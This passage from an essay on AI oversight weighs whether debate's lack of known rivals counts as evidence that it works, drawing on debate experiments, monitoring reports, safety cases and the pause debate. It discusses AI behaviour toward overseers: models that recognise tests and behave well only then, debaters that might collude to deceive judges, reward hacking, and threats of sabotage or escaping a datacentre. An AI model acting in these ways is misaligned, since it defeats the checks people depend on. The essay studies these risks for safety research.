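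These percentages are predictions from lines fitted to the results of early-2025 models, not observed frequencies. They are useful because someone could test them by running the same games with the models of late 2026 and checking whether the results fall on the old lines. If they did, oversight research would have a successful forecast of the kind that Dawid's argument needs, though for three of the games the forecast is that oversight would fail.

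### When debate helps an AI judge

Developers would use debate mainly to decide which of a model's answers to reward in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, reports an experiment on this use. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The experiment compared this setup with consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check.

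The experimenters scored the judges on how well they recognised right and wrong answers, weighting the two equally. Debate raised the score for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
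| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. This is the more valuable kind of improvement, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

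Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and failed for the other two. The gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain this pattern. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit.

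This result is promising because it suggests a check that developers could run in advance. But the researchers found the condition by looking at the same five pairs it explains, and they call it a hypothesis. To test it, they would have to predict the outcome for new pairs. Checking whether a critic beats the judge also requires the correct answers, which developers won't have for the tasks where they need oversight most.

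### When debate helps people

The original debate proposal was meant for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 of them in five experiments, along with a range of AI judges. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

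Debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single consultant did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When several people judged together, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but guessing would give 50% accuracy, and after a debate more than four in ten people still chose the false statement. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was not statistically significant.

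Results for AI judges were mixed. When researchers did not first try to give the judge a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. In groups of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted the right one.

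The two 2026 studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the May experiment, a critic could point to a specific input that made a program fail, and the judge could check it. Judges in the October experiment had to decide whom to believe about facts they couldn't look up. Some of the AI judges also started at around 85%, which left less room for improvement. Debate may help weaker AI judges mainly when it gives them something to check. If so, its success on code is poor evidence about tasks where nothing can be checked.

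### Oversight outside the laboratory

Regular use of scalable oversight protocols by leading AI companies could provide another kind of track record, but as of October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of such use.

Companies do use simpler monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December, says that one leading AI agent is typically used to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it produces. This differs from the protocols Bodkin and colleagues had in mind, since the monitor may be just as capable as the agent it watches. It is still the closest thing to a practical record, and that record is getting worse. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties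 that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The institute had predicted this. In May 2026 it published a report on how oversight might degrade, based partly on 25 expert interviews and introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The report warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened, and test results over the next seven months supported this warning. A track record requires predictions of this kind, which concern stronger systems and are supported by later evidence. But this one is evidence that researchers can foresee problems with oversight, and it doesn't support any method for solving them.

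### From today's systems to stronger ones

Even a long list of successes with current models would leave open whether the team could extrapolate from them to later models. Cosmologists faced an extreme version of this problem when, as Wolf notes, they applied a theory of gravity tested within the solar system to distances more than 15 orders of magnitude greater. They had good reason to, because general relativity makes definite claims about what happens at those distances, and astronomers could eventually check some of them.

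A line fitted to test results contains no such claims. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game rises with general ability only between two thresholds. Below the lower one, a player is too weak for extra ability to help, and above the upper one, the player has little left to learn. The researchers confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

This matters for the finding that more capable debaters did no better at misleading judges. Engels and colleagues expected this result because the debaters oppose each other. But the measurements would look the same if all the models tested were still below the threshold for an effective kind of deception, and models above it might get better at misleading judges quickly. If a deceiver gained 400 Elo points while the overseer stayed the same, an overseer that had been winning half the time would win only 9% of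 the time.

The debaters in the experiments also followed their instructions. Engels and colleagues assume that the two sides argue against each other, and note that advanced agents might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. A method could pass every test with obedient debaters and still fail when debaters have a reason to collude.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is weaker evidence of ordinary behaviour if the model recognises it as a test. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model for approved cybersecurity and biomedical users, and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

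Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that models trained with a working oversight method behave well in 95% of tests, and that models trained with a method that doesn't work behave well in 40% of the tests they fail to recognise. Ten good results in ten unrecognised tests would then raise the probability that a method works from 0.34 to more than 0.99.

Suppose that a badly trained model suspects a test 96% of the time, and behaves as well as a properly trained one whenever it suspects one. It will pass about 93% of its tests. The same ten good results now raise the probability that the method works only from 0.34 to 0.39, and more tests of the same kind add little.

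This is close to the worst case, because a model may suspect a test and behave no differently, and a model that really has good aims would behave well either way. Awareness of being tested also matters less when experimenters measure whether a judge can find the right answer than when they measure whether a model will misbehave. But it could still affect debate experiments if a debater that recognised a test held back its most effective false arguments. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, so later entries in the track record could be weaker evidence than earlier ones, even if every method passed.

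### Debate and interactive proofs

If the field's record is thin, unexpected explanations might partly make up for it. The best candidate is debate's link to interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory that studies how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover.

Lechner and colleagues explain the link with logical formulas. It may be very hard to find true and false values that satisfy a long formula, but anyone can check them. A debate extends this idea to several turns. The proposer has a winning strategy if there is an opening argument such that, for every reply, there is a further argument, and so on, until the judge accepts. For suitable problems, that strategy exists only if the proposed answer is correct. A judge with modest computing power could therefore settle problems that are far too hard for it to solve alone.

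Irving, Christiano and Amodei used the connection to motivate debate in their first paper on it, so this property was part of the design. In Dawid's terms, debate solves the problem it was built to solve, which is no surprise. It would have been remarkable if people had invented debate to train chatbots and only later discovered that it had this property.

The link also isn't specific to debate. Researchers have since used ideas from interactive proofs to design oversight methods that need no second debater. Dawid acknowledges this gap in the argument from unexpected explanations. The connection may be between the problems themselves, and so support a whole family of solutions.

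Lechner and colleagues also question whether complexity theory describes the right advantage. It models a capable AI system as one with far more computing power than its judge. They argue that no physically possible system, however intelligent, is likely to solve the worst cases of the theory's hard problems. Programs that seem to do so, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. The advantage of future AI systems may therefore be mostly that they know things people don't. The theorems are less informative about how to oversee such a system.

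A method that turned out to solve a separate oversight problem would be a better candidate for an unexpected explanation. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly. This result is useful, but it is close to what a better judge should achieve by design.

### How mature the field is

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared problems, methods and standards that let scientists in a mature field build on each other's work. Alignment researchers borrow methods from experimental science, engineering and theoretical computer science, and they don't agree on how much weight each kind of result deserves. Such a field would have trouble producing a track record, because its researchers would disagree about which methods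 had succeeded.

Research on debate no longer fits this description very well. Carro and colleagues trace a line of experiments in which each group took up a question earlier groups had left open. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but not consistently when the judge could see everything. The May 2026 study found a condition that separated its successes from its failures. Other researchers moved from judging debates to training models on them. One 2026 experiment improved models' accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate training could reduce such exploitation.

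This is cumulative science by any ordinary standard. The researchers use similar designs, report failures and try to explain each other's results. They are also getting steadily better at saying when debate helps today's judges. But they have no agreed test that a method must pass before people may expect it to work on systems more capable than their overseers. Physicists, by contrast, knew for decades what finding the Higgs boson would involve, and could say afterwards that the theory had passed.

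The team can still give the existing results some weight. Suppose it generously counts them as two successes out of three in the table of earlier methods, and sees a 20% chance that a record made with today's systems applies to far more capable ones. If the record doesn't apply, the method's probability stays at 0.43, its value after the failed search. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8 × 0.43, or about 0.46. Even three successes out of three would raise it only to 0.52, so at this stage the team would gain more from evidence that results carry over to stronger systems than from another success with current ones.

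## What the argument can justify: working on a method or relying on it

Taking into account the failed search and a discounted track record, the safety team puts the probability that its method works at about 0.46. Whether that is high enough depends on what the team wants to do with the method. People who point out that a method has no rivals may mean that researchers should work on it, that it will probably work, or that developers should use it because they have nothing better.

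Working on a method requires money for salaries and computing time, so even a small chance of success can justify it. To claim that the method will probably work, the team needs a probability of success above 0.5, which it doesn't have. Whether to use the method also depends on how bad a failure would be and what else the developers could do, so using it can be right at a probability of 0.1 or wrong at 0.9.

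### Working on a theory without accepting it

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Scientists can sensibly pursue a theory they aren't ready to accept.

Frank Cabrera applied this distinction to Dawid's work in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* (2018). Some critics accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method, while Dawid wants philosophers to take a wider view of it. Cabrera thinks both sides confuse reasons for working on string theory with reasons for believing it, and that Dawid's three arguments are better reasons for working on it than for believing it. A long search that found no alternatives could then justify spending a career on string theory, without anyone having to claim that the search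 made the theory more likely to be right.

Dawid had already answered this kind of reading in 2017. He accepts that physicists assess untested theories largely to decide what to work on, and that some of their reasons for choosing a theory have nothing to do with its viability. For example, it may be efficient to finish an existing theory before starting a tedious search for another, or to start afresh and avoid worn-out ways of thinking. But he argues that these reasons are convincing only if all the candidates are about equally promising. The strongest reasons for working on a theory are reasons to think it viable, so physicists still have to estimate viability to decide what to pursue.

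This shows that pursuit depends on probability, but the probability need not be high. If two oversight projects cost the same and would be equally useful, a rise from 0.34 to 0.43 in one method's probability could determine which to fund, but it would not be enough to justify accepting the method.

### "Sufficiently well tested to use"

Dawid also objects that physicists want knowledge for its own sake. He says it is worth knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs, even if nobody ever settles the question. Likewise, if string theory is probably viable, he thinks knowing this tells us something about the universe, whether or not anyone can test the theory.

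He contrasts physics with fields that aim at practical use. Medical researchers may assess an approach to a disease only to decide whether to work on it, because their ultimate goal is a cure that is "sufficiently well tested to use".

Dawid doesn't discuss AI here, but oversight belongs with medicine. Developers want to know how likely debate is to work so they can decide what to build, test and deploy. By medicine's standard, a method that nobody has tested under relevant conditions is still a research project, even if experts give it a probability of 0.9. One of Dawid's two objections to Cabrera's reading therefore doesn't apply to alignment research, so the reading suits alignment research better than it suits physics.

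Rovelli credits most of the success of Western medicine to checking statistically whether remedies work, which he describes as not trusting non-empirical arguments. He also says that no sensible person would entrust her life to a prediction of string theory, although the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%. Even if Polchinski's figure is right, a treatment with a 1.5% chance of killing the patient would be acceptable only for a very serious illness.

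Doctors sometimes use drugs that have not passed their trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can give a seriously ill patient access to an unapproved drug if it finds that there is no comparable or satisfactory alternative and that the potential benefit justifies the risk. The patient's eligibility depends partly on the lack of an alternative, but the doctor needs other evidence that the drug might help.

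### Using a method as a last resort

People can argue similarly for an untested oversight method. If developers are going to deploy a very capable system anyway and have only one method for supervising it, they should use that method. This argument is about a decision, so it requires no claim about how many rivals are possible, and it can hold even if the failed search for rivals has made the method less likely to work. In the earlier example of an unforgiving problem, the method's probability of working fell from 0.28 to 0.16, but the team still had nothing better.

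A current example is CA23's LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026). CA23 interprets the strategy as racing to build the most capable AI that Anthropic can control, then using the lead to do alignment research. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed, but counts in its favour that it is "one of the very few fully-laid-out plans" for lasting safety. These views are compatible because a shortage of plans is a reason to consider even bad ones.

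The table below gives invented values to the team's options, from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for a very capable system that people reliably control. The last four columns show each option's average value at different probabilities that the method works. Three of these probabilities come from earlier examples: 0.34 before the search, 0.43 after the search fails, and 0.61 after a thorough search fails.

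| Option | Method works | Method fails | At 0.10 | At 0.34 | At 0.43 | At 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with the method | 100 | 0 | 10 | 34 | 43 | 61 |
| Deploy without it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, and competitors wait too | 70 | 40 | 43 | 50 | 53 | 58 |
| Wait, but competitors do not | 15 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

Deploying without the method is worth 5 because the system might behave well anyway. Deploying with a method that fails is worth slightly less, because people who trust a faulty method will be less careful. Waiting delays the benefits, but it gives researchers time to test the method and look for another. If competitors don't wait, a less careful company will probably deploy first.

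If the team can only deploy with the method or without it, using it is right whenever its probability of working is above 0.05. If everyone can wait, that threshold rises to 0.57. The ordinary failed search then doesn't change the decision, because it raises the probability only from 0.34 to 0.43, and waiting is better at both values. Only the thorough search raises the probability above 0.57.

A failed search also lowers the value of waiting if it suggests that few rivals are possible, because the team is then less likely to find a better method in the extra time. Lowering the 40 in the table to 30, for example, would reduce the threshold from 0.57 to 0.50. But time spent testing the existing method would be just as useful as before.

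*alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to a popular last resort, the plan to have slightly superhuman AI systems work out how to align much more capable ones. On this view, companies that adopt the plan are admitting that the problem is too hard for them, and are relying on a technique nobody has used. If a team uses a method because experts failed to solve the problem properly, that failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, so it affects the probability that the method will work as well as the decision to rely on it.

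### Whether developers can wait

In October 2026, the writer Scott Alexander set off a dispute about this with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that AI companies and countries that worry about alignment should stop even if others carry on. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Plan A is a global pause, which would be best but probably won't happen. Plan C covers everything else, and includes much of humanity's chance of success. Alexander therefore thinks people should work for Plan A without damaging Plan C, and that stopping unilaterally would damage it.

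Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely and that Plan C matters, but expects reasonable calls to stop to help both plans.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the companies that care most about alignment race ahead of the rest, pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and use their lead to make one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin objects on moral grounds. He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that, and that racing to beat the bad guys fails this test.

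The objection also exposes a weakness in the last-resort argument. If several companies each race because they expect the others to, they are partly responsible for their lack of a better option. Each is right that waiting alone would achieve little, but only because the others reasoned the same way.

Alexander doesn't deny that waiting would be better. In a later reply, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies that care most about alignment second. Much of the dispute is therefore about which row of the table the companies are in. With the values above and a 0.43 probability that the method works, waiting is better only if competitors are more than about 77% likely to wait too.

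Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander overlooked a better kind of pause, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody else stops. The company then loses much less if the attempt fails. Suppose it loses only a little time before resuming, so that deploying with the method is now worth 90 if the method works and still 0 if it fails. The pause is then worth trying if the chance that competitors will follow is above about 30%. But Irving warns that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause had influenced others, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

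On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This shows that a leading company can delay on its own, at least briefly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He calls six weeks very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees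 to projects including alignment.

Six weeks is enough time to do a lot of testing, but little time to invent a method. Five years passed between the original debate proposal and the first protocol in which an honest debater with realistic computing power could always win. A team that delays for a few weeks will therefore probably learn more about its current method than about possible rivals.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes safety progress from capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A failed search for oversight methods is evidence about safety progress but not about whether companies and governments could show restraint, so the team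 can't conclude from it that deploying is the only option.

### The worse the error, the more evidence

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must consider how serious a mistake would be when deciding whether their evidence is strong enough. For example, they should require much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

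A simple formula expresses this for oversight. Let G be what the developer gains by relying on a method that works, and L what it loses by relying on one that fails, both compared with its next-best option. Relying on the method is worthwhile if its probability of working is greater than

L / (L + G).

If the loss and the gain are equally large, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is ten times the gain, it is 0.91, and if the loss is a thousand times the gain, it is 0.999. In the worked example, even a perfect search for rivals could raise the probability that the method works only to 0.90, so it could never justify relying on the method if the loss is more than nine times the gain. To raise that probability from 0.34 to 0.999, the team would need evidence about 1,900 times as likely if the method works as if it does not. The team's failed search was only about one and a half times as likely.

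The formula also explains why a last resort needs so little evidence. If the only other option is to deploy with no method, the developer has almost nothing to lose by trying one, because a catastrophe counts fully as a loss only if the developer could have avoided it. In the payoff table, L is then 5 and G is 95, which gives the threshold of 0.05. If everyone can wait, L is 40 and G is 30, which gives 0.57.

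People can act on a method without accepting that it works. The economist Charles Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that when several theories fit the data, policymakers can choose a policy without first deciding which theory is correct. Researchers can report the range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow. Manski warns against "incredible certitude", or exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. One form is wishful extrapolation, where people use untenable assumptions to extend findings beyond the cases they studied.

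The safety team can do this with its own range. When it varied the initial probability of "no rivals", the method's probability after the failed search ranged from 0.21 to 0.67. If competitors would also wait, waiting is better by 25 points at the bottom of that range, and deploying is better by about 7 points at the top. A team that wants to limit its largest possible regret would wait, without having to agree on a single probability first.

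### A failed search in a safety case

Before a company relies on an oversight method, it could set out its reasons in a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and three colleagues, shows what one might require. Its hypothetical example is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The safety case has to show that the agent won't sabotage the research or cause other serious harm.

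The sketch divides this into four main claims:

- Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- An agent that plays the game this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

These claims do not include the claim that debate has no rivals, and a failed search for other oversight methods would not directly support any of them. Buhl and colleagues expect the structure of their argument to carry over to better protocols, so a company could replace debate and keep much of the case.

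A different kind of failed search, one for missing risks, could help. At several points, the sketch lists the ways something might go wrong and needs a reason to think the list is complete. For example, it names three threats from the agent: sabotaged papers, malicious code and escape from the datacentre. The claim that there are no others would rest on threat modelling with outside experts. If those experts searched hard for another threat and found none, that would be some evidence that the list is complete. This is close to the kind of claim for which Dawid's argument works best.

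| What the case needs | Evidence in the sketch | Could a failed search for further problems help? |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters can play well with realistic computing power | A mathematical proof | No |
| The agent has not avoided useful strategies during training | Exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide | No |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, and comparison with known answers where possible | Only to find further biases |
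| Small errors do not change a debate's outcome | Left blank | No |
| The list of ways a debate could favour a false answer is complete | Red-teaming | Yes |
| The list of threats from the agent is complete | Threat modelling with experts | Yes |
| Avoided strategies are the main reason training might fall short | Left blank; "mostly a hunch" | Yes |

Even a complete list of problems would not show that the developers had solved them. That takes tests or proofs, and the result can depend heavily on how often the agent takes bad actions, which only tests can measure. Suppose that effective sabotage takes ten bad actions, that the agent performs 1,000 actions per run, and that its bad actions are independent of each other. If 0.1% of its actions are bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions in one run is about one in nine million. If 1% are bad, the chance is about 54%. This calculation would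 be too optimistic if the agent coordinated its bad actions or carried plans over from one run to the next.

In other industries, the lack of a better option is an accepted consideration in safety decisions. British regulators expect operators to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so an operator can argue that no practicable improvement remains. But this argument normally works only if the risk is already below a tolerable limit. An oversight team would likewise need evidence that the risk was tolerable before it could cite its failure to find anything safer.

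*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases because they tend to justify a finished system at deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce harm. A team that started its safety case early could record which oversight methods it had considered and why it rejected them. Reviewers could then see how thorough the search had been while there was still time to change the method.

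### Whether the argument discourages rivals

Rovelli worries about how scientists use arguments like Dawid's. He writes that those who have devoted their lives to a theory find it hard to let go, so they defend it with non-empirical arguments. For example, the Large Hadron Collider failed to find the supersymmetric particles that string theorists had predicted, and he thinks this should have lowered their confidence dramatically.

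Oriti is more concerned about what happens to rival theories. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that even a true theory turns into a prejudice if nobody contests it. Rivals also make the favoured theory easier to test, because they can lead scientists to experiments nobody would otherwise have imagined. Oriti doesn't mind if individual scientists cling to a theory they find promising, as long as the community keeps developing others, which he says it must do to avoid dogmatism.

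In 2020, Dawid replied to critics that recognising the significance of no-alternatives arguments is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes, not to suppress them. The worked example supports this, since a thin search that found no rival added only 0.02 to the method's probability, while a thorough one added 0.27. People who want to use the argument to support debate therefore have a reason to fund a serious search for its rivals. If funders stop supporting work on rivals because none has appeared, further years without one add no evidence for debate.

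But people can misuse the argument, which, properly understood, encourages them to look for rivals. A funder who hears that debate has no alternative may give debate all the money. In the worked example this would be a mistake, because the most probable situation after the failed search, at 0.60, was that many rivals existed but were too hard to find. Better searchers or tools might find one.

The three philosophical positions suggest different ways to spend money on alignment research. Rovelli's position favours testing existing methods over making further arguments for them. Oriti's position favours developing neglected proposals, such as market making, until they could replace debate, even if they look less promising now. Dawid's reply gives funders a reason to pay for determined attempts to find a rival, but funders could spend less on this once enough capable and independent people had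 failed to find one.

A funder can reasonably support the search for a rival method even if it thinks finding one is unlikely. Suppose that ten teams are available and that debate has a 0.43 chance of being workable. If it is workable, each team working on it has an independent 30% chance of making it ready in time. Suppose also that there is a 0.2 chance that a workable rival is within reach, and that if one is, each team looking for it has an independent 20% chance of finding and developing it. If all ten teams work on debate, the chance of getting a working method is about 42%. If seven work on debate and three on rivals, it is about 45%, assuming that the two efforts succeed or fail independently. Splitting the teams does better because the last few teams added to debate raise the chance of success less than the first few assigned to rivals.

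A company that has already built its plans around debate benefits if a search for rival methods finds nothing, so it is a poor choice to run that search. An independent funder could offer a prize for any method that meets requirements published in advance, and pay for detailed reports of failed attempts. The prize would give searchers a reason to succeed, and if nobody won it, outsiders could judge from the reports how hard people had tried.
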